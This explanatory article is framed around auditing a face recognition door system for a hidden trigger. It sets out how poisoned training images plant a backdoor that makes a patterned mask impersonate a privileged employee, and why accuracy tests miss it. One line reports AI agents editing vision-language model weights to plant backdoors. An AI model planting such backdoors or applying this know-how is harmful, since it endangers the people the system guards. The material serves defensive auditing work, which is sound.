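# Auditing a face recognition model for a hidden trigger

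## The audit problem and its terms

A face recognition model takes a photograph of a face and returns a name. Whoever trains or edits the model can hide a rule in it, so that it identifies ordinary photographs correctly but returns a chosen wrong name when the face carries a particular pattern. An audit for a hidden trigger is a search for such a rule before anyone relies on the model.

Suppose a company wants to replace its door badges with face recognition cameras. It numbers its 100 enrolled employees from 1 to 100. A contractor sends it a new model and 2,000 test photographs, twenty of each employee, and the model identifies 1,980 of them correctly, which is 99%. Nobody in the photographs wears a face mask. But one mask, printed with a certain pattern, makes the model return "person 12" for whoever wears it, and person 12 may enter nearly every room. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep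 Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) outlines much the same scenario, in which face recognition replaces the badge system and the attacker wants to pass for an employee with high privileges.

### What arrives in the file

The model in the example is a *classifier*, a function that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of classes, here the 100 employees. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels goes in as 150,528 numbers, and 100 numbers come out, one score per employee. The highest score decides the name. (A plain classifier has no way to answer "none of these", so a stranger gets an employee's name too. Many deployed systems instead compare faces by similarity, using a list of numbers called an embedding.)

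Between input and output the numbers pass through a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early demonstration of the attack, write layer $i$ as

$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_{i-1}$ is the list of numbers from the previous layer (for the first layer, the photograph itself), $\phi$ is a fixed non-linear function, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are numbers that training determines. People usually call all the learned numbers *weights*, and an image model has millions of them. *Training* uses photographs labeled with the right names and adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers across the whole collection as close to those names as the procedure can.

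A *test set* is a collection of named photographs kept out of training. Gu and colleagues describe the usual acceptance rule, in which the buyer chooses a target accuracy, measures the delivered model on the test set, and accepts the model if it reaches the target. An attacker who knows this rule wants the model to reach the target on ordinary photographs and to give the attacker's chosen answer on special ones, but the rule checks only the first.

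Reading the file does not help the way reading program code would. Gu and colleagues point out that the attacker has to work the mask detector into the weights of the ordinary network, because a buyer who had specified the network's structure would notice a second, smaller network added to detect the mask and override the main one. The company receives millions of numbers with no indication of what any one of them is for.

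### Backdoors and how to measure them

A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone hides in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. The pattern is the *trigger*, and the wrong name it produces is the *target label*. In the example, the trigger is the patterned mask and the target label is person 12. Many researchers call a backdoor a "Trojan".

The trigger can be an everyday item such as makeup, a hat or a pair of glasses, according to *From Detection to Correction* (2025), but it must be rare where the model operates. *TrojAI*, the public description of a research programme on backdoors run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, explains that a common trigger would spoil the model's normal performance and make its users suspicious. A plain blue surgical mask would therefore be a poor trigger in a hospital, where the model would soon misidentify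 many of the staff as person 12. In an office where people seldom cover their faces, the same trigger might go unnoticed for years. If the trigger were a printed pattern that only the attacker owned, nobody else would set it off by accident in either place.

Two measurements describe a backdoored model. *Benign accuracy* is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly, 99% in the example. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target label. It makes sense to exclude photographs of person 12 from the attack success rate, because "person 12" is their correct label.

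A backdoored model can have high benign accuracy and a high attack success rate at once. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with and without seven ordinary objects, including sunglasses, earrings and a bandana. They then trained face recognition models with each object as a trigger. With the bandana, a model using the common VGG16 design reached 100% benign accuracy and a 98% attack success rate. Models without a backdoor assigned the target label to 10% of the images, as expected with ten people; the expected figure for 100 people is 1%.

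The backdoor is not always so well hidden. On another design, DenseNet, the bandana backdoor lowered benign accuracy from 100% to 94%, and the earring backdoor lowered it to 63%, a score that a buyer would reject. Wenger and colleagues' classifiers also had to tell only ten people apart, and a quarter of the training photographs were *poisoned images*, which carry the trigger and have the target label. Their result establishes that a worn object can control a face classifier that has a perfect test score, but it is weaker evidence on how easily an attacker could do this to a large system.

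### Three ways to go wrong on a masked face

If the auditor photographs some employees in masks and the model misidentifies them, the errors have at least three possible explanations, which call for different responses.

The trigger may be any mask at all. If so, the model has learned to associate a covered mouth and nose with person 12, and an auditor can expose the trigger with ordinary surgical masks.

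Alternatively, the trigger may be a single pattern. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the model identifies different people as the target when they wear one particular pair of reading glasses, even from different angles, but another pair has no effect. An auditor who tests such a model with surgical masks would find nothing wrong.

The model may also be poor at recognizing covered faces without anyone having tampered with it. In *Adversarial Mask*, Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) drew plain masks onto photographs and ran them through a well-known model not designed for masked faces. The average similarity between a photograph and the stored record of the same person, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.73 for bare faces to between 0.40 and 0.43 for blue, black and white masks. A drop of that size need not make a system unusable. In a later trial with a real camera,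 the system still identified at least 83% of the participants in each ordinary mask.

What separates the three is where the wrong answers go, and for which masks.

| Explanation | Result with ordinary masks | Result with the one patterned mask |
|---|---|---|
| Any mask is the trigger | Person 12 | Person 12 |
| One pattern is the trigger | Mostly the right name | Person 12 |
| The model is poor at covered faces | Errors spread over many names | Errors spread over many names |

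Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. A backdoored model can also be bad at recognising covered faces, so that ordinary masks cause scattered errors while the patterned mask still produces person 12. Errors concentrated on one person also don't prove that anyone planned them. If person 12 was the only employee who wore a mask in the training photographs, the model could learn the same link without any tampering. Researchers call this a *natural backdoor*. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of IARPA's programme, gives the example of a model that always associates cows with grass. It also reports that false alarms were a major problem throughout the programme, and that the detectors had often flagged ordinary model mistakes.

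### A backdoor for everyone, or for one person

The mask in the running example works for every wearer. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection on Open-Set Classification* (2024) calls this kind of backdoor *all-to-one* and a backdoor that works for a single person *one-to-one*. In a one-to-one version of the example, the model would return "person 12" when person 57 wears the mask and would name everyone else correctly, with or without the mask. Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, built face recognition models with one-to-one backdoors. Each model identifies one randomly chosen impostor as one randomly chosen victim.

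The one-to-one version is much harder to find by trying masks on people. Even if the auditor had the right mask and photographed all 99 employees other than person 12 in it, a backdoor that never fails for person 57 would show an overall attack success rate of about 1%, no more than a clean model might produce by chance. The auditor has to look at the rate for each wearer separately. Wang, Yao and colleagues, who introduced an early method for detecting backdoors in *Neural Cleanse*, note that an attacker might restrict a trigger to certain classes of input to escape detection.

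### Adversarial examples

A mask can also defeat a model in which nobody has planted anything. An *adversarial example* is an input modified to make a trained model go wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to the terminology from the US standards institute NIST, places adversarial examples at the deployment stage, after training, whereas a backdoor enters before or during delivery. Gu and colleagues draw the contrast by likening adversarial inputs to bugs in non-malicious models.

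The mask in the title of Zolfi and colleagues' paper is an adversarial example. They took honestly trained models, placed a blank mask on photographs of 100 people, and adjusted its colours with an optimisation procedure to minimise the wearers' similarity to their own stored records. Then they printed the mask on fabric. In the camera trial, the system identified 3.34% of the people who wore it.

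Wang and colleagues instead distinguish the two by saying that an adversarial modification works only on the image it was made for, while a backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images. This criterion fails for the printed mask, since one pattern worked for nearly every wearer. Reese and colleagues concede that the two look very similar from the outside. The remaining difference is whether somebody put the weakness into this particular model.

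If the model has a backdoor, the company can remove it by switching to a clean replacement, and it has reason to question the contractor. If the model is instead vulnerable to an adversarial pattern, a replacement may well have the same weakness. Zolfi and colleagues found that their pattern also worked on models they had not used to design it. An auditor who finds a pattern that misleads the model therefore still has to determine whether a backdoor is the cause.

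### Who could have planted it

An attacker needs an opportunity to influence the model before delivery and another to show the trigger to the camera afterwards. Several parties have the opportunity to influence the model, and a mask makes it easy to show the trigger.

A data supplier can slip poisoned images into the model's training set. Chen and colleagues achieved an attack success rate above 90% with only about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, assuming an attacker who knew nothing about the model or the rest of the data. The supplier may also pass on poisoned images unknowingly. Reese and colleagues recount a demonstration by the security researcher Will Pearce, who observed that large image collections are often spread across many web domains, that some domain registrations lapse, and that anyone who buys a lapsed domain can change the images there.

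A hired trainer has even more power. In the setup Gu and colleagues study, the buyer sends the trainer a description of the network and gets back weights. Before returning them, the trainer may add training images, change the training settings or write the weights by hand.

The attacker could also be the host from which a buyer downloads a finished model, or a stranger who uses the host. Wang and colleagues mention someone who modifies a public model and posts it as an "improved" version. This attacker needs no part in the original training. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023), for example, presents simple weight changes that make a model err only on specific people. Hosts can also be breached. According to Reese and colleagues, researchers at the security firm Wiz gained unauthorised access to both public and private models on the sharing platform Hugging Face.

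Finally, an insider at any of these organisations, or at the company itself, already has legitimate access. Chen and colleagues think a single member of a data collection team would be enough.

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues knew of no hidden triggers in use outside research, and the programme's detectors had found no coordinated attack among the models they examined in public repositories. This is limited reassurance, because those detectors may miss a well-made backdoor. Still, an auditor who sees something odd should take innocent explanations seriously. The list of suspects also implies that an honest contractor can unknowingly deliver a backdoored model, so the contractor's reputation is no substitute for examining the weights.

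### What the auditor has to work with

The auditor typically has the model's weights and some clean photographs labelled with the right names. Wang and colleagues assume the auditor has these and the computing power to run and modify the model. The training data are usually unavailable, as Reese and colleagues observe of models from outside vendors and public repositories, so the auditor cannot search them for a suspicious number of masked faces labelled "person 12". Other access varies from case to case. An auditor may also have the training code, or may have only an online service that answers queries.

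The auditor also doesn't know the trigger. The reader of the example knows about the patterned mask and person 12, but the company has only a file and a score of 99%. Any of the 100 names could be the target label. If the backdoor works for only one wearer, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs of wearer and target to consider for each mask the auditor tries.

An audit therefore starts with simple, direct checks and moves on to more laborious ones. The auditor first establishes which files are under examination, where they came from and what access is possible, and then tests the model on faces in masks of many kinds. The next step is *trigger inversion*, which uses optimisation to search for a small change to the image that makes the model give many different faces the same name. The auditor then examines the weights for signs of a backdoor and compares the model with others built for the same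 task. Finally, the auditor judges how much confidence the combined results deserve and decides whether to reject the model, repair it or restrict its use.

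## How a classifier learns to fail only on masked faces

An attacker can train a backdoor into a face classifier without writing any special code. In the running example, the attacker adds poisoned images of various employees wearing the patterned mask to the ordinary training photographs, and the classifier learns the backdoor through standard training.

### The training objective

Training needs a number that measures how wrong the model is. A classifier first converts its scores $s_1, \dots, s_{100}$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

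$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The *loss*, or cross-entropy, on a photograph with label $y$ is then $-\log p_y$. It is close to 0 when the model assigns nearly all the probability to the labelled name, and it grows without limit as that name's probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the weights to make the sum of the losses small.

With poisoned images in the training set, the sum has two parts. Wenger and colleagues write the objective as

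$$\min_{\theta}\ \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta, x_i, y_i)}_{\text{clean loss}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell(\theta, x'_j, y_t)}_{\text{attack loss}}$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\ell$ for the loss on one image. The clean loss covers $n$ ordinary images $x_i$ with their true names $y_i$. The attack loss covers $m$ poisoned images $x'_j$, all with the target label $y_t$.

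The training program adds up the losses on all $n + m$ labelled photographs without making this division, so an honest engineer who uses a poisoned collection minimises the attacker's objective without knowing it.

### Why one network can satisfy both parts

The two losses would conflict if the attacker relabelled bare-faced photographs. If the same photograph of person 57 appeared once as "57" and once as "12", no model could fit both labels. At best, it could give each name half of the probability, for a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on each copy. The mask removes the conflict because person 57 with a bare face and person 57 in the mask are different inputs, so the model can give them different outputs.

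An example with invented scores shows why training finds such a function. Suppose the poisoned images have had no effect yet, and a bare-faced photograph of person 57 gets a score of 10 for "57" and 0 for every other name. The model then gives "57" a probability of 99.6%, and the loss is 0.004. The patterned mask hides part of the face, so in a masked photograph the score for "57" falls to 6. The poisoned image is labeled "12", which has a probability of only 0.2%, so the loss is 6.2. One such image adds as much to the total loss as more than a thousand bare-faced photographs that the model already gets right.

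Training lowers the loss by moving each score against its slope. For cross-entropy, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k} = p_k - [k = y]$$

where the bracket equals 1 for the labelled name and 0 for all others. On the masked photograph, the slope for "person 12" is 0.002 − 1 = −0.998, so training pushes that score up almost as hard as it can.

A crude way to comply would be to raise person 12's score by 15 on every photograph. That would fit the poisoned images, but it would also turn every bare-faced employee into person 12, by 15 points to 10, and the clean loss would soar. The clean photographs therefore push back against any change that affects them too. They don't push back against a change that depends on the mask, because none of them contains it. Suppose some unit in the network outputs $h = 1$ when the patterned mask is present and $h = 0$ otherwise, and it feeds into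 person 12's score with weight $w$:

$$s_{12} = s_{12}^{\text{face}} + w h$$

With $w = 15$, the masked photograph scores 15 for "12" and 6 for "57", so the classifier gives person 12 a probability of 99.98%. On a bare face, $wh$ is 0, so the scores and the loss of 0.004 don't change.

The same process produces the unit. The gradient from person 12's score passes back through the earlier layers and strengthens whatever responds to the feature that the poisoned images share. Because the images show different people, the mask is the feature they share most consistently.

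Gu and colleagues found units of roughly this kind in a backdoored network for traffic signs. Three groups of neurons (the individual units of a layer) near the output became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Worn objects may leave a less distinct trace. Wenger and colleagues compared neuron activity on photographs with and without their triggers and found correlations from 0.33 to 0.86. They suggest that real objects resemble things the network already represents. A single switch is a useful way to explain how a backdoor works, but an auditor can't count on finding one in the weights.

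### How much room a backdoor needs

A network can store the extra rule only if its ordinary task leaves some capacity unused. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) describes the attack as learning two classifiers in one and defines a *memorization capacity*, which is roughly the number of additional sets of inputs, irrelevant to the ordinary task, that a family of models can label arbitrarily while still labeling the ordinary inputs correctly. If the capacity for images with triggers is zero, a backdoor of this type is impossible, and if it is at least $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once. Masked faces count as irrelevant if the ordinary data contain only unmasked faces.

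The extra rule also reduces accuracy very little. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) shows this for a simplified network, which develops a trigger detector only when some training images are poisoned. When the poisoned share is small, the detector's strength is proportional to that share, while accuracy on clean images changes only with its square. Halving the number of poisoned images therefore roughly halves the detector's strength but cuts the effect on accuracy to a quarter.

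A model often learns the trigger before it has finished learning the ordinary task. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) tracked nine attacks on image classifiers, and in all nine the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few passes through the data. In six of them, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes. However, *BackdoorBench* (2024) found that models sometimes learn the attack of Gu and colleagues more slowly than the ordinary task, though the attack still ends with a high success rate. A company that receives only the finished weights never sees these losses.

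A backdoor attack doesn't always succeed. *Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) reports that success depends on the share of poisoned images, the size of the trigger and the complexity of the model. It also reports that some training settings produce models that are accurate on clean images and resist the backdoor. The company in the example can't rely on this resistance, because the contractor chose the training settings.

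### From digits to sunglasses

In 2017, Gu and colleagues asked whether a single network of the usual structure could both perform its ordinary task and detect a trigger. They first used images of handwritten digits, with one bright pixel in the corner as the trigger, and tried all 90 combinations of true digit and target digit. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without the trigger, and in some cases it was 0.05 points below. At most 0.09% of the triggered images did not receive the attacker's chosen label.

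Gu and colleagues then tested American traffic signs, using a yellow square at the bottom of the sign as the trigger. The backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the trigger as speed limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The squares in the training images were digital, but a physical object could also activate the backdoor. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and took a single photograph of it, the network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

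Later that year, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to faces, with an attacker who could only add photographs to someone else's collection. The collection held roughly 600,000 images of 1,283 people. With digitally drawn purple sunglasses as the trigger, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of around 90%. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed between 97.5% and 98.0% in these experiments, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without poisoned images.

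Fifty-seven images are only about one in 10,000 of that collection. But the average person in it has some 470 images, so the poisoned ones would make up about a tenth of those labeled with the target's name. Chen and colleagues point out that counting images per person would still not expose them, because the counts were already very uneven.

The choice of object made a great difference. In one variant, the attacker made the glasses barely noticeable in the training images and later wore them fully visible. Fifty-seven images were again enough for the purple sunglasses, but with large black-framed reading glasses the attack succeeded only 7.25% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the face. If so, a face mask is a convenient trigger because it covers even more.

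Chen and colleagues got mixed results with real glasses. Five friends each posed at five angles in sunglasses and five in reading glasses, for 50 photographs in all. The researchers tested each friend on a model trained without photographs of that friend. With the sunglasses, two of the five passed for the target in every photograph after only 40 poisoned images, but the other three did not do so even after 200.

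More recently, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) included face masks among the triggers they tested in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*. They used the same collection to train 50 backdoored models, each with a different trigger chosen from masks, sunglasses, hats, bow ties and fake moustaches in various colours and shapes. With 500 poisoned images per model, the attack success rate averaged 99.19%, and the lowest was 87.24%. Benign accuracy averaged 98.34%, slightly higher than the 97.86% of a model without a backdoor. Raj and colleagues added all the objects digitally and did not report results for masks separately, so their result is good evidence about what a network can learn but weaker evidence about a masked person in front of a camera.

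### Real objects on real faces

The most thorough evidence on worn triggers comes from Wenger and colleagues. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, an outlined face tattoo, a filled-in face tattoo, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. The volunteers posed indoors and outdoors against different backgrounds.

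A dataset of ten people is too small to train a face recognition model from scratch, so Wenger and colleagues took three models that already recognised faces, replaced the last layer and retrained the last two layers. They set aside a fifth of the clean photographs for testing. They repeated each attack with each of the ten people as the target and averaged the results. The table gives benign accuracy, then attack success rate, with a quarter of the training images poisoned.

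| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 100% / 10% | 99% / 10% | 100% / 10% |
| Dot stickers | 98% / 100% | 90% / 98% | 90% / 96% |
| Sunglasses | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 99% / 94% |
| Outlined tattoo | 99% / 99% | 90% / 99% | 92% / 95% |
| Filled-in tattoo | 99% / 99% | 90% / 99% | 93% / 95% |
| White tape | 98% / 98% | 97% / 95% | 94% / 81% |
| Bandana | 100% / 98% | 100% / 99% | 94% / 98% |
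| Earrings | 92% / 69% | 89% / 58% | 63% / 85% |

The bandana, the closest of the seven to a face mask, worked as well on ResNet50 as on VGG16. Attack success remained high when Wenger and colleagues blurred and compressed the test photographs and added noise to them, and it was 95% on faces taken from new phone videos of people wearing the bandana.

A quarter of the training images is a far larger share than Chen and colleagues needed to poison, but the number of poisoned images is closer to theirs. Four-fifths of the 535 clean photographs is 428, so about 143 poisoned images would make up a quarter of the training set. The models and triggers differ too much for a firm rule, but a supplier who can contribute a hundred or so photographs is already a plausible attacker.

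Such a supplier would normally control the photographs of only some of the people in the model. To simulate this, Wenger and colleagues combined their ten volunteers with 65 public figures and chose one of the public figures at random as the target. The attacker could poison only the volunteers' photographs, and a quarter of those carried the trigger. The attack succeeded 98% of the time with the bandana, 100% with the sunglasses, 85% with the dots and 68% with the tape. In a few further tests with up to 500 people, the bandana and the sunglasses still succeeded more than 95% of the time. In the running example, the attacker could therefore have targeted person 12 without that person's involvement and without handling any genuine photograph of them.

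The attacker may not need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger object. Wenger and colleagues pasted pictures of the sunglasses and the bandana onto ordinary portraits, trained models on the edited images, and tested them on photographs of people wearing the real objects. The real objects worked about as well as the pasted ones. Chen and colleagues had needed a mixture of real and edited photographs, but their edited glasses were faint and they poisoned only a tiny share of the training data.

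Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, used another method to test whether a digital trigger still works in front of a camera. They took an existing backdoored model that recognised 2,622 people and had a coloured square as its trigger, printed the square, and had eight volunteers hold it next to their faces. The printed square succeeded about as often as a digital one in the same position, but the model was usually less confident in its answer, which could matter at a door that opens only above a certain confidence. None of the volunteers was among the people the model was trained to recognise, so an outsider could also use this trigger.

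### Why the trigger should be on the face

Earrings were the only trigger that clearly failed in the experiments of Wenger and colleagues. Tattoos about as small worked well, so size doesn't explain the failure. To test whether position mattered, they digitally moved the earring to the middle of the face and retrained the VGG16 model. Benign accuracy rose to 100% and attack success to 99%. When they moved the bandana and the sunglasses down to the neck, attack success fell from 98% to 72% for the bandana and from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses, and benign accuracy fell to 93% and 90%, respectively.

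Wenger and colleagues argue that a face recognition model bases its decisions on the middle of the face. They mapped the image regions that contributed most to the answers of a model with the earring backdoor, and facial features still dominated. When a model hardly responds to the trigger, it can reduce the attack loss during training only by learning something else, in this case facial features that happen to be common in the poisoned images. Some people without the trigger share those features, so the model gives them the target's name too. This accounts for the lost accuracy, and the researchers confirmed that mistakes on clean photographs tended to go to the target label.

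An off-face trigger can therefore still work, but benign accuracy may fall. On DenseNet, sunglasses moved to the neck had a 100% attack success rate, and benign accuracy was 82%.

Pasquini and Böhme's square worked best in photographs where it didn't touch the face, which seems to contradict this, but the square's position may have contributed little to the high success rate. Those photographs showed smaller faces, on which the original model, without a backdoor, had already made more mistakes. The backdoored model turned many such mistakes into the target label. The disagreement hardly matters for the company with the door cameras, because a face mask sits in the middle of the face, where both studies found triggers that work.

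### What decides how narrow the trigger is

The attack loss rewards the model for outputting "person 12" when the patterned mask is present, but the pattern, the colour and the covered mouth all explain that label equally well in the poisoned images. Only the clean images can rule any of them out. If the clean set includes people in ordinary masks with their correct names, a model that reacts to every covered mouth misidentifies those people, and training pushes it towards the pattern. This correction doesn't happen if all the clean faces are unmasked.

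Wenger and colleagues observed this with their own triggers. They photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, including masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery, and counted how often each one set off a backdoor by accident. More than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. The sunglasses backdoor was much more selective. The accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did.

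The difference came from three volunteers who wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three and trained again, all 15 pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time. The same effect may explain why other glasses never activated the backdoors in Chen and colleagues' work, since their clean collection probably included many people in glasses.

An attacker can narrow a trigger by adding correctly labelled images of similar objects to the training data. Wenger and colleagues did this with five other bandanas, which made the accidental activations much rarer but did not eliminate them. Raj and colleagues used the technique to build backdoors that need two objects together, such as a hat and a bow tie. Their training data included correctly labelled faces with only one of the two. The models gave the target label to 99.95% of the images with both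 objects and to 1.2% of the images with only one.

Many ordinary masks are thus likely to set off the backdoor unless the attacker takes care to prevent it, which can reduce the number to almost none. Training data with many correctly labeled photos of people in surgical masks would also narrow the trigger, even if the attacker never thought about it.

### Why the accuracy test passes

Suppose a test set has $N$ photographs, of which $k$ show the trigger. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on photographs without the trigger and $c$ its accuracy on those with it. The overall accuracy is

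$$A = \frac{(N-k)\,a + k\,c}{N}$$

If the backdoor never fails, $c$ is 0 (leaving aside photographs of the target), and the backdoored model's accuracy is $k/N$ lower than that of a model that correctly names everyone wearing the trigger. With 10 trigger images among 10,000, the difference is 0.1 percentage points. Chance alone produces differences of that size. For a model with a true accuracy of 99%, the standard error on 10,000 photographs is $\sqrt{0.99 \times 0.01 / 10{,}000}$, also about 0.1 percentage points.

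When a test set contains no trigger images, $k$ is 0 and the backdoor does not lower test accuracy. The company's test set has none, so the model gets 1,980 of the 2,000 photographs right whether the patterned mask triggers the backdoor every time or never. Testing another 200,000 bare-faced photographs would give a more precise estimate of $a$ but no information about $c$.

An accuracy test can still catch a poorly chosen trigger if it lowers $a$, as the earrings did. But the contractor can run the same test before delivery and pick a better trigger. Comparing accuracy with that of a model without a backdoor can't rule out a backdoor either, because the backdoored models of Raj and colleagues were slightly more accurate on average than the one without a backdoor.

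The calculation is the same however the backdoor got into the model. Someone with access to the weights can also edit them directly, without training. *TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026) showed in November that AI agents can do this to vision-language models, which process images and text together.

If the test set includes a few trigger images, the list of wrong answers is more informative than the accuracy. A model for 100 people with 99% accuracy makes about 100 ordinary mistakes on 10,000 photographs, or roughly one per name if they are evenly spread. Ten masked faces would add ten mistaken identifications as person 12. Pasquini and Böhme saw this concentration in their model, where almost every misidentified face with the trigger received the target label. The company can look for the same pattern, but it must first test the model on masked faces.

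## Backdoors in systems that compare faces by similarity

A classifier for 100 employees goes out of date when the company hires someone, because it has no score for the new person. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) point out in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* that practical systems commonly use a different design. The model turns each face into a list of numbers, called an embedding, rather than a name. The system then compares this embedding with those stored for the people it should recognise. Researchers call such a system *open-set* because the people it recognises need not appear in its training data.

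A backdoor in a model that compares faces by similarity has to change the result of a comparison, because the model has no separate score for each person that a trigger could raise.

### From photograph to match

The company first *enrols* each employee by having the system compute an embedding from a photograph and store it. At the door, the system computes an embedding from the camera picture through the same steps and looks for a stored one that is similar enough. The details below come from the systems that Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025) built for *SoK*, a study of backdoors in complete face recognition systems.

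1. A detector network finds the face in the picture and locates five landmarks on it, including the eyes.
2. An alignment step rotates and scales the face so that the eyes always land on the same two points of a square image. This is ordinary geometry with no learned weights.
3. A liveness network, or antispoofer, rejects faces that appear to be printed photographs or replayed videos.
4. A feature extractor, the embedding model proper, turns an image of 112 by 112 pixels into 512 numbers.
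5. A matcher compares those numbers with the stored ones.

The usual comparison is cosine similarity. Two embeddings $e_1$ and $e_2$ match if

$$\frac{e_1 \cdot e_2}{\lVert e_1 \rVert \, \lVert e_2 \rVert} \ge \delta$$

The left side is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, with only two numbers per face, a stored embedding of (1, 0) and a new one of (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8, which is a match at a threshold $\delta$ of 0.5. A new embedding of (0, 1) has a similarity of 0, which is not a match.

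Whoever runs the system chooses the threshold. A higher threshold lowers the *false match rate*, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person, but it also makes the system reject more genuine employees. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this rate as the success rate of a "zero-effort" impostor, who just walks up and tries. The door in the example searches 100 records, so at a false match rate of one in 10,000, a stranger has roughly a 1% chance of matching somebody.

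### How the trigger gets into the embedding

Engineers train an embedding model with a temporary last layer that does have names, one for each person in the training data. The layer holds a direction for each name, and the score for name $j$ depends on the angle $\phi_j$ between that direction and the embedding. A common loss for a photograph with label $y$ is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\phi_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\phi_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\phi_j}}$$

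where $s$ is a fixed scale. This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier with one addition, the margin $m$, which makes the labelled name's angle count as larger than it is. Training therefore keeps pulling a face towards its own direction even after the right name has the highest score. Photographs of one person end up close together and those of different people far apart. The engineers then discard the last layer. If the training data held thousands of people, the remaining network also separates people it has never seen.

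If some training images show various people in the patterned mask, all with the same label, the loss pulls their embeddings towards one direction. Discarding the last layer removes the label but doesn't change the rest of the network, so masked faces still map to the same region of the embedding space. Two strangers who wear the mask then have similar embeddings, and the system accepts them as one person.

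The attack can open a door only if someone's stored embedding lies in that region. Le Roux and colleagues assume an accomplice inside the organisation who enrols while wearing the trigger. In the running example, person 12 enrols in the patterned mask, and anyone who wears it can then enter as person 12. If everyone has enrolled with a bare face, the mask should match nobody. The attackers choose the victim or accomplice at enrolment, not during training, so they could use the same file at several companies with a different "person 12" at each.

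Enrolling in disguise may be easier than it sounds. In *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) surveyed users and found that people were rarely supervised when they enrolled, and that some systems let them upload their own photograph. A company that photographs every employee bare-faced at reception is much harder to attack this way.

The attackers might not need an accomplice if the contractor had photographs of the company's staff and labelled the poisoned images as person 12. Training would then pull masked faces and person 12's bare face towards the same direction, so a masked face could match person 12's ordinary enrolment record.

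### Why one trigger rarely matches everyone

A trigger that matched every enrolled person would be even more dangerous, since the attacker would need no accomplice. Guo, Tondi and Barni built such a backdoor in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021), using the attacker's own face as the trigger. They trained a network on pairs of photographs labelled "same person" or "different people", and in some pairs they replaced one photograph with the attacker's and set the label to "same person". According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoning 1% of the pairs gave an attack success rate above 90%, and the network was 94% accurate on untouched data.

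But their network passed the differences between two lists of features through two more trained layers to produce the answer, instead of comparing embeddings by cosine similarity. Those layers can learn to output "yes" for a certain kind of difference, no matter how unlike the two faces are.

Under cosine similarity, a single embedding cannot match everyone, because it would have to lie close to all the stored embeddings, and training has spread those apart. If the stored embeddings were all at right angles to one another, the squares of any embedding's similarities to them would add up to at most 1, so it could match at most $1/\delta^2$ of them at a threshold of $\delta$. At a threshold of 0.35, that is 8 people out of 100. Real embeddings are not exactly at right angles, so this is only a rough limit.

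Le Roux and colleagues tried to train match-anyone backdoors into five embedding models, and the attack success rate never exceeded 15.2%. The attack succeeded most often on the models that had learned their ordinary task least well.

In one of these failed attempts, Le Roux and colleagues put a patterned covering on random training faces and shuffled the names. As a side effect, the finished model matched 99.5% of pairs of different people when both wore the covering, but produced practically no false matches when only one did. An auditor who compared covered faces only with bare-faced records would have passed this model.

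Models without a backdoor have a much weaker version of the same flaw. A "MasterFace" is an artificial face designed to resemble as many people as possible. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) found that such faces did no better than a zero-effort impostor when their designers had used a different model from the one under attack. Paik and colleagues later did better by buying access to the commercial service that the target system uses. Within 30 tries, their faces succeeded up to 9.5 times as often as zero-effort attempts. The absolute risk is still small. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, where their largest gain was 8.17 times, 30 tries would succeed at most about 2.4% of the time.

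### Do classifier backdoors carry over?

Most of the evidence on worn triggers, including the experiments with bandanas and sunglasses, comes from classifiers. Voth and colleagues found that backdoors built for classifiers mostly fail when the same models compare faces by similarity. They tested four well-known face recognition models, trained to distinguish 5 to 100 people.

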